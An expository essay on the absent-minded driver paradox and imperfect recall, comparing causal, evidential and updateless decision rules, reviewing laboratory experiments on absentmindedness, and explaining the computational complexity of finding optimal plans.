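An evidential driver does find out, because he considers continuing at every visit. He values each plan at 1 − p + 2p² on the road, as he did at the bar, so p = 1 is the only EDT equilibrium. The review for time consistency gives the same answer. A driver who always exits is sure he is at the first intersection, and if he can decide what he will do at the second, he prefers to continue at both. Being able to revise his later actions leads him to the best plan here, although it led him away from the best plan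 with the original payoffs.

### Two choices that have to match

Dai's driver has only one information set, so an evidential driver can change the whole plan at once. Piccione and Rubinstein's third example has two information sets and the form of the password problem, where choosing L twice yields 1, choosing R twice yields 2, and a mismatch yields 0.

Suppose the agent plans to choose L both times. At the first choice it expects to choose L later, so switching to R would produce a mismatch and reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. At the second choice it believes it chose L earlier, so switching to R would again reduce its payoff to 0. It can't improve the plan by changing either choice alone, even though changing both would raise its payoff to 2.

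Piccione and Rubinstein contrast this with a property of perfect-recall problems that they call "no single improvement". If an agent with perfect recall can't do better at any information set by changing only its action there, its plan is optimal. In the password problem, an agent that remembered its first choice would have separate information sets after L and after R. It would plan to repeat R after R, and would then see that choosing R at the start was worth 2. An agent that forgets has to use the same second action in both cases, so its plan to choose L second makes R look bad at the start.

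If the agent chooses R with probability q the first time and r the second, its expected payoff is

(1 − q)(1 − r) + 2qr.

The slope in q is 3r − 1 and the slope in r is 3q − 1, so there are three equilibria, with q and r both 0, both 1/3, or both 1. They are worth 1, 2/3 and 2, respectively.

These are also the EDT equilibria, because the problem involves no absentmindedness. An evidential agent that plans L twice is therefore stuck with that plan, just as a causal agent is.

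It could escape if it treated its choice at one information set as evidence about its choice at the other. Suppose it expects to choose R again with probability d if it chooses R now, and to choose L again with certainty if it chooses L now. Choosing R is then worth 2d and choosing L is worth 1, so R is better if d is above 1/2. The definition of EDT equilibrium excludes this reasoning by holding the plan fixed at every other information set.

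Conitzer's coloured rooms example is a reason to want that restriction, because Beauty loses money by treating her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in another. An evidential agent that drops the restriction does better with the passwords but worse in the coloured rooms, so dropping it is not a general solution. Choosing a whole plan in advance works in both cases, since the agent would choose R twice and Beauty would decline the bet in both rooms.

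### A worse plan that looks better on the road

In these examples the best plan is at least as attractive on the road as its rivals. Aumann, Hart and Perry have an example in *The Absent-Minded Driver* where a worse plan seems more attractive once the trip is under way. Their highway has three intersections that look alike. Exiting at the first pays 7, at the second 0 and at the third 22, and driving past all three pays 2. The expected payoff at the start is

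7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

Its slope is −7 + 44p − 60p², which is zero at p = 7/30 and p = 1/2, so both are CDT equilibria. p = 0 is also an equilibrium, because the slope there is negative and the driver already always exits. Always continuing (p = 1) is not an equilibrium, because the slope there is −23 and he would rather exit.

| Plan p | Value at the start | Belief in first, second, third intersection | Value at an intersection |
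|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1, 0, 0 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 0.78, 0.18, 0.04 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 50/7 ≈ 7.14 |

The last figure in the table comes from averaging over the driver's possible positions. If he continues with probability 1/2, he can expect 6.5 from the first intersection, 6 from the second and 12 from the third, so

(4/7) × 6.5 + (2/7) × 6 + (1/7) × 12 = 50/7.

The forum writer dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, asks why a driver at an intersection shouldn't switch from the plan to exit to a plan of continuing with probability 1/2, since an expected payoff of 50/7 is more than 7.

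Aumann and colleagues compare the driver to people in a game with several equilibria. None of them can select an equilibrium alone, so something outside the game, such as custom, has to settle which one they play. The driver acts at several times, and because he is absentminded, he can coordinate these actions only before he sets out. He should choose p = 0 then. If he chose 1/2 or 7/30 by mistake, Aumann and colleagues think he should stick to it on the road.

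dadadarren finds this ad hoc. People who play a coordination game may well all pick the equilibrium with the highest payoff, and it isn't clear why absentmindedness should stop the driver from doing the same. The post also objects that if the driver always ends up with the plan that was best at the start, the values he calculates at an intersection play no part in his decision.

One can answer the original question without settling what the driver can coordinate. The values 7 and 50/7 belong to drivers with different beliefs. A driver who always exits is sure he is at the first intersection. With that belief, continuing with probability 1/2 from now on is worth 6.5 to him, and he prefers the 7 he gets by exiting. A driver who has been continuing half the time thinks he may be further along. With his beliefs, exiting for certain is worth

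(4/7) × 7 + (2/7) × 0 + (1/7) × 22 = 50/7,

which is exactly what he expects from his present plan. So the plan with p = 1/2 loses to always exiting under one set of beliefs and ties with it under the other. It comes out ahead only if the driver evaluates each plan with the beliefs that go with that plan and then compares the results.

Counting trips shows why such a comparison is misleading. Out of 800 trips with p = 1/2, about 400 end at the first exit, 200 at the second, 100 at the third and 100 past all three. The payoffs add up to

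400 × 7 + 200 × 0 + 100 × 22 + 100 × 2 = 5,200,

or 6.5 per trip. If he records the final payoff at every intersection he visits, he writes down each 22 three times and each 7 only once. The entries add up to 10,000 over 1,400 visits, which is 50/7 per visit. If he always exited, the 800 trips would bring in 5,600. He would have fewer visits to record, and more money.

In a comment on dadadarren's post, JBlack makes the same diagnosis with a road of 1,000 intersections. Turning off at the first pays $100, at the second nothing, and at any later one $101, while going straight through pays nothing. A driver with a 2% chance of turning off at each intersection averages about $99.00 per trip, less than the $100 he would get by always turning off at the first. But about 96% of his trips get past the second intersection, and these trips are so long that they account for nearly all of his visits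 to intersections, so his average per visit is about $100.92. The absentminded driver is one person who gets paid once. JBlack thinks the average per visit would be the relevant figure if instead a lottery assigned a different selfish driver to each intersection and everyone who made a decision received the final payoff.

A commenter on Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that a figure of this kind is still right for pricing bets offered separately at every intersection, like the forgetful passenger's tickets. But a higher price for such bets doesn't make a plan better, because the driver collects the payoff from only one trip.

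A driver who chooses between plans by their average per visit is doing what the evidential thirder does. With three intersections, the evidential thirder maximizes

(7 − 7p + 66p² − 60p³)/(1 + p + p²)

and chooses a p of about 0.495. This looks worth about 7.14 to him on the road, and it costs him half a point per trip as judged at the start. The apparent advantage of p = 1/2 is therefore another case of counting long trips too many times. It doesn't show that thirding gives the wrong beliefs, since a causal thirder who compares actions under a single set of beliefs never makes this comparison.

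### Reasons for preferring the plan that is best in advance

An agent that can randomize could choose the self-ratifying plan with the highest ex ante expected payoff. This is always the ex ante optimal plan, so the agent never has to give up expected payoff to have a plan it would keep. Selecting among plans by ex ante payoff still needs a justification, though, and it would be circular to say that doing so gives the best ex ante result.

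A comment on Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* lists several other reasons. One is that an agent which selects plans this way is reflectively stable, meaning it has no wish to change how it decides or to hide evidence from its future self. Suppose instead that the driver with three intersections expects to use whichever equilibrium has the highest value on the road. At the start he foresees an average of 6.5, so he would give up as much as half a point for a device that forced him to exit. Once on the road, he wouldn't give up anything to remove the device, because he would know that he was at the first intersection, where exiting gets him 7 and the alternative is worth 6.5. This seems a good reason, because the driver with the device is content both before and during the trip.

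Another reason in the comment assumes that all possible courses of events are real, either as possible worlds or as branches in quantum mechanics. If so, it would be parochial for the agent to evaluate its plan only from the position it occupies. This reason seems weaker, because someone who counts visits could accept that all the branches exist and still say that a branch with three visits contains more positions to care about than a branch with one.

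Some people, including dadadarren, deny that it makes sense to assign a probability to "this is the first intersection". They judge plans only by their value in advance, because they think a plan has no well-defined value on the road. The comment also says that choosing in advance is simpler and carries over better to agents that can't randomize. For example, the original driver without a random device has a best plan but no CDT equilibrium.

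All of this assumes that the agent can use the best plan once it has found it. Dai and Aumann and colleagues disagree about what the driver should do if he set out with the wrong plan. Suppose that, with Dai's payoffs, he left the bar planning always to exit. Aumann and colleagues' view implies that he should exit, since he expects to exit at the next intersection too. Dai would have him work out the best plan again and continue. Let s be the probability that he also works it out again at the second intersection, and assume that otherwise he follows his old plan. Continuing at the first intersection is then worth 2s and exiting is worth 1, so continuing is better if s is above 1/2. Aumann and colleagues say that the driver reasons the same way at both intersections, which seems to make s high. On that premise Dai's advice looks better, unless something other than the driver's reasoning, such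 as habit, determines his later action.

In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein mention that the game theorists Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman defend plans other than the ex ante optimum as reasonable. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, tries to reconcile several of the responses to the driver's problem, and observes that Gilboa's two agents and Aumann's single driver lead to the same calculations. But he also describes an approach in which the driver assumes that his choice now will govern any later visit too, as in the review for time consistency, and so arrives at 4/9 in the original problem. Lipman objects to the idea that there is "one true way" to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation. Binmore thinks the right way to proceed will stay mysterious until there are satisfactory algorithmic models of the players.

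Their case is strongest for an agent without a planning stage. If the driver first thinks about the problem at an intersection, and his resolutions do persist, he has some reason to ask what is best from here on. How an agent works may then determine which plan it settles on, as Binmore suggests. A sensible driver could end up at 4/9 this way, but he has less reason to aim for it if he can plan ahead, because the optimal plan is worth more.

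Lipman's assumption doesn't always single out one plan either. With Dai's payoffs it leaves only p = 1, an improvement on the causal review. On the highway with three intersections it leaves two plans. One is to always exit, and the other is to continue with probability about 0.41. The second is worth only 6.45 at the start, but a driver who followed it would again find nothing to change.

### Which choices an agent can coordinate

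Abram Demski, who writes on the same forums as Dai, once equated three ways of choosing: causal decision theory with SIA (the causal thirder), evidential decision theory with SSA (the evidential double halver), and UDT1.0, the first version of updateless decision theory. Demski relied on Taylor's theorem and on a similar result that Caspar Oesterheld gave in a comment on Taylor's post.

These theorems show that every ex ante optimal plan passes each review, but plans that are not ex ante optimal can pass too, as in Dai's driver and the password problem. Demski recognized that updateless agents can coordinate with themselves in a way that causal thirders can't, but he counted this as an advantage of a later version, UDT1.1, over all three. Dai replied that the three already differ from one another, and Demski added the correction to his post.

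An agent that follows causal decision theory with thirding can't coordinate its choices even within a single information set. An evidential double halver can coordinate its choices across all visits to one set, but not across different sets, because under Oesterheld's definition it evaluates changes to the action for one observation at a time, with the rest of the policy fixed. An agent that picks the best whole plan can coordinate its choices both within and across sets.

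| Way of choosing | Choices it can change together | Plans it may keep with Dai's payoffs | Plans it may keep in the password problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | None | p = 0, 1/4 or 1 | L twice, R twice, or R with probability 1/3 each time |
| Evidential, double halving | All visits to one information set | p = 1 | L twice, R twice, or R with probability 1/3 each time |
| Best whole plan | All choices | p = 1 | R twice |

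Dai ranks UDT1.0 above the evidential double halver because UDT1.0 can probably coordinate some choices made after different observations. It can't coordinate all of them, because it works out one output at a time. The discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* includes a variant of a game in which two copies of an agent receive different observations and have to return different numbers, 1 or 2. Both prefer that the first copy return 1 and the second return 2, rather than the reverse. When the first copy considers returning 1, it can't derive a particular payoff, because the payoff depends on what the other copy returns and there is no obvious proof of what that will be.

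UDT1.1 avoids the difficulty by choosing the whole map from observations to outputs. There are four such maps if the copies don't randomize, and the best one assigns 1 to the first observation and 2 to the second. Each copy can work this out separately and carry out its own part. If the two successful outcomes were equally good, the copies would also need to break the tie the same way, or each might carry out half of a different plan.

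## What the decision tree leaves unspecified, and what experiments show

A decision tree specifies the agent's moves, payoffs and information sets, but not how many of its choices the agent can change together. Piccione and Rubinstein group the missing details into four questions. What can the agent decide, and in particular, can it decide when to decide? Is there a planning stage, or does the agent decide only when it acts? Can it change its plan along the way, and if so, more than once? Can it use random devices? The answers don't affect which behaviour is optimal when the agent has perfect recall, but for the driver they can change both the plan he keeps and its value.

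### Deciding early or late

The driver does best by committing at the bar to a plan worth 4/3. If he decides on the road instead, and his decision also governs the next intersection, the only plan he will keep is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth 32/27. He would therefore give up as much as 4/27 of a point to commit at the bar.

The agent in the match nature game would give up as much as half a point to postpone its choice until it has seen the chance move, provided it can then stick to its decision.

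The planning stage also gives the driver a plan to base his beliefs on. In *Incorporating Different Frameworks to Interpret Imperfect Recall*, Dong (2022) describes a circle in which an agent's plan determines its beliefs at an information set, and the agent uses those beliefs to choose the plan. Dong breaks the circle by splitting the agent into a planner, who chooses before the problem starts, and a "doer" at each decision point. Each doer takes its beliefs from the planner's plan and chooses only its own action. A confident planner expects the doers to follow the plan, while a knowledgeable one expects them to recalculate.

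This difference can matter a lot for the driver. Doers who recalculate will always continue if the plan's probability of continuing is below 2/3, and always exit if it is above. At exactly 2/3 they are indifferent, so a knowledgeable planner can count on the payoff of 4/3 only if indifferent doers stick to the plan. If they would exit instead, the planner does best to choose a probability below 2/3, so that both doers continue and the trip ends at the motel for a payoff of 1.

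Without a planning stage, the driver has to look for a plan that ratifies itself. If he controls only his present action, he still finds that he should continue with probability 2/3 under the original payoffs. With Dai's payoffs he would find three such plans, and no earlier decision would settle which one he is following.

### Changing the plan more than once

In Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis, a driver who reviews his plan on the road should switch from 2/3 to 1/3. Whether the switch is a good idea depends on how often he reviews the plan. He can't choose to review it at only one of the intersections, because he would have to recognize that intersection. As Dong points out, an absentminded agent that reconsiders at one visit has to reconsider at every visit to the same information set. At most, the driver could leave it to chance whether he reviews his plan at an intersection.

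Suppose that something prompts him to reconsider with probability ε at each intersection, and that he otherwise follows the 2/3 plan without thinking. When he reconsiders, he switches to a probability p′ that stays in force for the rest of the trip. If this happens at the first intersection, the trip is worth 4p′ − 3p′². If it doesn't, he reaches the second intersection with probability 2/3. There he either reconsiders, which is worth 4 − 3p′, or follows the old plan, which is worth 2. The policy is therefore worth

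ε(4p′ − 3p′²) + (1 − ε) × (2/3) × [ε(4 − 3p′) + (1 − ε) × 2]

at the bar. This is highest at

p′ = (1 + ε)/3.

If he hardly ever reconsiders, he does best by switching to about 1/3, as the review recommends, but if he reconsiders at every intersection, he should keep 2/3. Switching to 1/3 changes his expected payoff by ε(1 − 2ε)/3, so it helps him if ε is below 1/2 and hurts him if it is above.

So the review is sound advice for a driver who rarely reconsiders and whose new resolution lasts. A lasting resolution works like a small piece of memory, and the decision tree doesn't specify whether the driver has it.

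### Coins that are too coarse

Piccione and Rubinstein ask whether the agent can use random devices, but it also matters which ones. Suppose the driver has a single fair coin and can toss it once at each intersection. He can then continue with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. When he plans at the bar, 1/2 is best, with an expected payoff of 5/4. But if he later considers changing only his present action, continuing for certain is worth 2 and exiting is worth 4/3, so he prefers to continue without tossing the coin. The two certain plans fail as they did without a coin, so none of his plans passes the causal review.

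A second coin lets him continue with probability 3/4, which is worth about 1.31 at the bar. Now he continues slightly too often, and exiting looks better. No fixed number of fair coins gives exactly 2/3, so the problem remains however many he adds, although the loss at the bar soon becomes negligible. An ordinary die solves the problem because it can give exactly 2/3. The ability to randomize is therefore not enough for the theorem that optimal plans pass the causal review. The agent also has to be able to shift its probabilities by small amounts, or happen to have a device that produces the right one.

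### Orders and descriptions

Battigalli fills one of these gaps with a rule that an agent can revise its later choices only at information sets its old plan would never have reached. His reason is that an agent relies on its plan to decide what to do and also, when nothing seems out of order, what to believe about its earlier moves.

In his own example, the agent can leave with 3 or play on. If it plays on, it sees one of two equally likely outcomes, then either stops with 2 or guesses the outcome later, getting 5 or 6 if the guess is right. The rule rejects a plan to leave, because the agent can rewrite everything that would follow if it played on.

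Another bad plan that passes is to play on, guess after the first outcome, stop after the second, and always guess "first". This is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5, half a point less than the optimum. The agent can't improve it by guessing after the second outcome, because it would later assume it had seen the first one and guess wrong.

Battigalli thinks the rule is even more compelling when the agent is a team. If a partner makes the final guess, the first player can't use an unplanned move to signal which outcome occurred, because the partner will interpret the move according to the old plan. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had described a bridge partnership as a single forgetful player whose bidding conventions are part of its strategy.

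Piccione and Rubinstein accept the rule for some teams. They answer it with the example of the field officer from the opening section, who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell it whether to fire. In Battigalli's problem, an agent that could send itself such an order would always guess right and average 5.5.

But an order to guess "first" also reveals that the first outcome occurred, so the agent would no longer be in the same information set after both outcomes. In the officers' case there may be hundreds of possible positions and only two orders, so the artillery learns what to do and little else. A tree could represent this by giving the field officer a choice between two messages and the artillery an information set for each. The example therefore shows that an agent who forgets a description can still carry out a new decision, but it also supports Battigalli's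 demand that the tree include any such channel.

### What the agent knows about its own plan

Halpern made two proposals in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997). In the first, an agent reviewing its plan at an information set assumes that this is its first visit there. He identifies a class of problems with "partial recall", including the driver's problem, in which a plan passes this review exactly when it is optimal.

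The driver's own reasoning doesn't justify this assumption, but an outside event could. Suppose a friend always phones him at the first intersection and never at the second. He then knows where he is when the phone rings, but he can also continue when it rings and exit when it doesn't, which takes him home every time. Anything that reliably restricts the review to the first visit gives him a way to tell the intersections apart, unless he can't use it when he acts.

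Halpern's second proposal is to add the agent's knowledge of its own strategy to the model. An information set specifies which positions the agent can't distinguish, but not whether the agent knows which plan it is following. Suppose the driver leaves the bar with the 2/3 plan and can always tell which plan is in force. At the first intersection he could switch to continuing for certain. At the next, he would notice that he was no longer following the plan from the bar, infer that he had already passed an intersection, and exit for a payoff of 4. Knowing his current plan would let him tell the intersections apart, just as the tally on the dashboard would, and such a tally isn't allowed in the story.

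Halpern's proposal seems the more useful of the two, because it states an assumption that most of the other treatments leave implicit. Piccione and Rubinstein also single out his paper as the only reply that tries to enrich the model. In their later work on games, Halpern and Pass avoid the difficulty by having players choose and commit to their strategies before the game starts.

### One true model?

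Aumann and colleagues, Battigalli, Halpern and Gilboa make different assumptions, but all get 2/3 as the driver's probability of continuing. Only Gilboa's proposal has no planning stage. Their agreement is weaker support for 2/3 than it looks, because every proposal rules out a lasting change of plan at an intersection the driver can't identify. Lipman considers a driver whose choice does last, and gets 4/9.

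Lipman denies that there is one true way to model an agent with imperfect recall, and so rejects the idea that the tree already contains the right answer. Piccione and Rubinstein agree, and say that theorists "can at most clarify some of the logic" of the various ways to analyse such problems. Lipman seems right about the tree, since the same tree can describe people, teams and computer programs that differ in what they are able to change. But some answers can still be better than others for a particular driver. If we know how often he reconsiders, whether his resolutions last and what he can use as a random device, we can work out which policy earns him the most.

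### Should the model allow absentmindedness at all?

Excluding absentmindedness from the model avoids these questions. Selten's definition of a game does this, and he also argued for the stronger requirement of perfect recall. Battigalli quotes him as saying that game theory is about absolutely rational players with unlimited memory, so only teams can be forgetful. Excluding absentmindedness requires only that no path pass through an information set twice. According to *The Category of Node-and-Choice Forms* (2019), game theorists widely regard this requirement as very weak. Gilboa thinks that decision problems should always satisfy it.

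One reason to keep absentmindedness is that it is common. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) mention in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* that two of their mothers take daily pills for blood pressure and often can't remember whether they have taken that day's. Someone who always takes a pill when in doubt may take two, and someone who never does may take none. Dong's example is a shopper who has lost track of her card payments by the middle of the month and has to decide how much more to spend.

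Excluding absentmindedness also leaves out part of the driver's problem. By Isbell's theorem, an agent without absentmindedness never does better by randomizing, so a one-player tree without absentmindedness can't give the driver 1 for his best pure plan and 4/3 for his best random one. Gilboa avoids this by using two players, but excluding the asymmetric equilibria then requires both players to behave alike. That requirement isn't part of the tree, and it replaces the assumption that the driver can't tell the intersections apart.

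Rapsch's *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) extends Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's framework to games with outside uncertainty. In *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024), an earlier version of one of its chapters, no path can visit an information set twice. The paper calls this the Heraclitus property, presumably after the philosopher's remark that one can't step into the same river twice. The property follows from how the framework defines choices, without any extra condition, and the paper describes the phenomenon of absentmindedness as neither contradictory in itself nor at odds with the theory. This position is more modest than Gilboa's, because a theory that doesn't allow the two intersections to be one information set can still leave room to describe the forgetful driver in some other way.

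### Two people standing in for one driver

Economists have also tested how people behave in the driver's position. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods can't make people absentminded, so they tested Gilboa's model instead. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, describe that test's design. Two people form a team and receive the same payoff. One decides at the first exit and the other at the second, but neither knows which role they have. Nobody has to forget anything, because each person makes only one decision.

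When Huck and Müller repeatedly paired people at random, behaviour came close to the symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the probability that is optimal for the driver at the bar. When the same two people stayed together, they learned to coordinate, with one always exiting and the other always continuing.

The results support Gilboa's predictions about his own game, but they are weaker evidence about the driver, who has no partner to coordinate with. Deck and Sarangi add that people may care about their partner's payoff, or may like to give the partner a chance to decide, and either motive would make them exit less. Huck and Müller also didn't ask participants for a plan in advance, so their experiment can't show whether people would depart from one.

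### Forgetting under distraction

Deck and Sarangi tried to make individuals forget by overloading their attention. They tested 54 people at the University of Arkansas, using handheld computers in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, a participant saw a road map with three payoffs between $1 and $5 and chose to exit or stay on the road. In the same five seconds, the participant also had to match a letter to earn 10 cents. Each map appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The choice made on its first appearance applied to the first exit, and the choice made on its second appearance applied to the second exit.

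Afterwards the participants took a paid memory test. Not counting the maps from the first and last periods, they correctly classified an average of 7.53 out of 14 maps as seen or new, when guessing would give 7. They recognized 63% of the maps they had seen, but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones.

In the last phase, the participants chose a plan for four of the maps. They compared it to programming a car that could only exit at the first opportunity or drive to the end. The table shows where they ended up on four maps in the first phase, when they decided one exit at a time.

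| Payoffs: first exit, second exit, end | Took first exit | Took second exit | Drove to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $5, $2 | 65% | 14% | 22% |
| $2, $5, $3 | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| $1, $4, $3 | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| $2, $5, $4 | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The first map adds one dollar to each of the driver's original payoffs. Drivers without a random device should plan to stay on the road, which pays $2, but most people took the first exit and got $1. On this map, 54% planned to stay but ended up at the first exit, as did 57% on the second map. Participants averaged a little under $1.80 on the first map, less than they would have got by always staying.

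Deck and Sarangi read this as people getting caught in the paradox, but the last two maps suggest that some of the exiting had another cause. On both maps, staying pays more than the average of the two exits, so a driver who thinks he is equally likely to be at either has no reason to exit. Most people nevertheless took the first exit on the fourth map. It differs from the third only by an extra dollar at every destination, which shouldn't matter to someone maximizing their expected payoff.

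Levati and colleagues also point out that in the planning phase, a single choice applied to both exits, so nobody could plan to act differently at each. In the first phase, participants made two separate choices and could randomize at each. With payoffs of $1, $5 and $2, the best plan is worth $2 without independent draws and $2.33 with them. This change in the options could explain some of the difference between planning and acting. Deck and Sarangi later published a journal article titled *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* (2009).

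### Planning and acting with the same urn

Levati and colleagues designed their experiment to remove this difference. Their 144 participants, students in Jena, chose how many of the 100 balls in an imaginary urn were marked "continue" rather than "exit". A computer then drew a ball at each intersection. Participants filled one urn for both intersections in the planning stage, but in the acting stage they saw each map twice and filled an urn each time.

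Participants first planned for 56 maps, made from 14 sets of payoffs, each in four colours. They then saw each of these maps and 16 filler maps twice, making 144 decisions without a time limit. The sessions lasted about two hours, and participants earned €35.40 on average.

In half of the sessions, the researchers relied on the number of maps to make people forget. The first urn for a map applied to the first intersection and the second urn to the second. Participants remembered poorly, but after allowing for how far the session had progressed, they still put about two or three more "continue" balls in the first urn than in the second. They could also guess from the time, since a map late in the session was more likely to be a repeat. In the other half, the computer decided at random which urn applied to which intersection, so even someone who remembered a map perfectly couldn't know which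 intersection they were choosing for.

In ten of the payoff sets, the second exit had the highest payoff, as in the driver's problem. For all ten, in every version of the experiment, participants continued less often when acting than they had planned. The difference was significant at the 10% level in 37 of 40 comparisons. On average, the probability of continuing when acting was 69% of the planned probability when participants had to rely on memory, and 85% when the computer assigned the urns at random.

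One set of payoffs was 0, 40 and 10, ten times the driver's payoffs. The optimal probability of continuing is 66.7%. The averages were as follows.

| How participants lost track | Asked to guess where they were? | Planned | When acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many maps | No | 76.6% | 53.4% |
| Many maps | Yes | 78.0% | 44.4% |
| Random assignment | No | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| Random assignment | Yes | 74.1% | 69.4% |

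The 44.4% in the second row is almost exactly 4/9, the time-consistent plan, but this looks like a coincidence. Participants who guessed that they were at the first intersection continued with probability 84%, and those who guessed the second with probability 32%, so few of them can have reasoned their way to 4/9.

With random assignment, participants' guesses were no better than a coin toss, but they still acted on them; the corresponding figures were 75% and 59%. Another map paid 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end, so exiting is optimal both when planning and when reconsidering later. Participants continued only 2% of the time when planning, but 23% when acting. Levati and colleagues suggest that some of them behaved as if they knew they were at the second intersection, where continuing pays 30 instead of 10. Acting as if they knew their location could also explain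 much of the extra exiting on the other maps, even if no participant made Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation.

The gap between planning and acting doesn't clearly count against Aumann and colleagues either. Their driver keeps his plan to continue with probability 2/3 because it is optimal. If he had planned to continue 78% of the time, he would expect to do the same at the other intersection, and exiting now would look better. Given the driver's payoffs, the average planned probability of continuing was above the optimum in all four versions, so on both views drivers should exit more often than they planned.

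Maps where the average plan was too low are more informative, because a driver who changes only his present action should want to continue more there. On three of the ten sets of payoffs, the average plan was below the optimum in every version, but people still exited more when acting than when planning. With random assignment, only two of the six differences on those maps are significant at the 5% level, and some people's own plans may have been too high even though the average was too low.

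The design also makes thirders and double halvers agree in their beliefs. Participants always saw a map twice, even if they had exited the first time, in which case the second choice had no effect. Every history therefore passes through the information set the same number of times. Adding this inconsequential choice leaves a thirder's time-consistent plan at 4/9 but moves a double halver's from 1/2 to 4/9. It is hard to see why a choice with no consequences should affect what he does, so this seems another reason not to use double halving with fixed beliefs to review a plan.

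These experiments can show how people choose when they have lost track of their position, but they cannot show that exiting more often than planned is rational. The design also gives participants no reason to follow Piccione and Rubinstein's review. When participants were acting, each urn applied to a single intersection, so nobody could change what they would do at both. To test the review directly, an experimenter would have to let a new urn replace the old one for the rest of the trip, and offer the replacement only occasionally. With the driver's payoffs and an original plan of 2/3, participants who switched to 1/3 would earn more on average if the offer came at fewer than half of the intersections.

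## Computing optimal and self-ratifying plans

The driver chooses only one probability, so he can find his best plan with simple calculus. An agent with hundreds of information sets must choose hundreds of probabilities, and its expected payoff is a polynomial in all of them. The best plan maximizes that polynomial, and no known algorithm can find it quickly in every case. Plans that only have to pass the causal review are usually easier to find.

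### Turning a polynomial into a decision tree

Every decision tree gives a polynomial in a plan's probabilities. In their 2023 complexity paper, Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any such polynomial into a one-player problem with imperfect recall.

1. A chance move picks one term of the polynomial, with every term equally likely.
2. The agent makes one choice for each variable in the term, so a squared variable requires two choices. Choices for the same variable belong to the same information set.
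3. If the agent takes the action that the term requires every time, it gets the term's coefficient multiplied by the number of terms. Otherwise it gets 0.

Take the driver's 4p − 3p², which has two terms. A coin toss picks between them. After heads, the agent chooses once and gets 8 for continuing. After tails, it chooses twice and gets −6 if it continues both times. All three decision points are in one information set, and every other outcome pays 0. The expected payoff is

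½ × 8p + ½ × (−6p²) = 4p − 3p².

This tree has no highway and no home, but the best plan is still to continue with probability 2/3.

The construction works the same way with several variables. For 2x²y − 3xyz, an example from the 2026 benchmark study by Tewolde and colleagues, the first branch requires x twice and y once and has a payoff of 4, while the second requires x, y and z once each and has a payoff of −6. The agent is absentminded only about x, which appears twice in one term. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) has an example with a constant term, 2. If chance picks that term, the problem ends at once and the agent gets 8, which is the constant multiplied by the polynomial's four terms.

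The tree is not much larger than the polynomial, so a fast method for solving these trees would also maximize polynomials quickly.

### Three kinds of maximum

Tewolde and colleagues match each of the main solution concepts to a kind of maximum of the ex ante payoff.

- An ex ante optimal plan is a global maximum.
- An EDT equilibrium is a plan whose probabilities at each information set are the best possible while the probabilities at all the other sets stay fixed.
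- A CDT equilibrium is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point, or KKT point. This means that no small shift of probability, within the limits of 0 and 1, raises the payoff at a rate proportional to the size of the shift.

The third match follows from the slope identity for single visits. At a KKT point, all actions the agent uses at an information set have the same slope, and no unused action has a higher slope.

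The slope of the driver's expected payoff, 4 − 6p, is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, so he can improve on either endpoint. The only KKT point is therefore p = 2/3, where the slope is zero, and it is the global maximum.

The three kinds of maximum come apart in an example from the 2023 paper. The agent chooses between L, C and R at one information set, which it may visit twice, and between X and Y at another. If l, r and x are its probabilities of choosing L, R and X, its expected payoff is

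5lrx + r(1 − x).

| Plan | Ex ante payoff | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R with probability 1/2 each, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that always chooses C can get 5 only by choosing L on one visit and R on another. Changing its choice on a single visit can't achieve this, so always choosing C passes the causal review with a payoff of 0. If the agent shifted a small probability ε from C equally to L and R, it would gain 5ε²/4, which has no first-order term. The evidential agent considers large changes that apply at every visit, so it finds the mixture of L and R. But if it starts with R and Y, it has no reason to change its choice at either information set alone.

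### How hard it is to find the best plan

With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The input here is the tree with its payoffs and chance probabilities. The same is true under A-loss recall, where any memory loss can be traced to the agent forgetting its own actions.

Even deciding whether any plan reaches a target payoff is NP-hard in general when recall is imperfect. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem.

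One of the proofs uses logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". It is NP-hard to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables satisfies every clause. In the corresponding decision problem, chance picks a clause at random. The agent then assigns a value to each of the clause's three variables, one at a time, and gets a payoff of 1 if the clause is true. Each variable has one information set, so when the agent assigns a value to A, it doesn't know which clause chance picked. The agent can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

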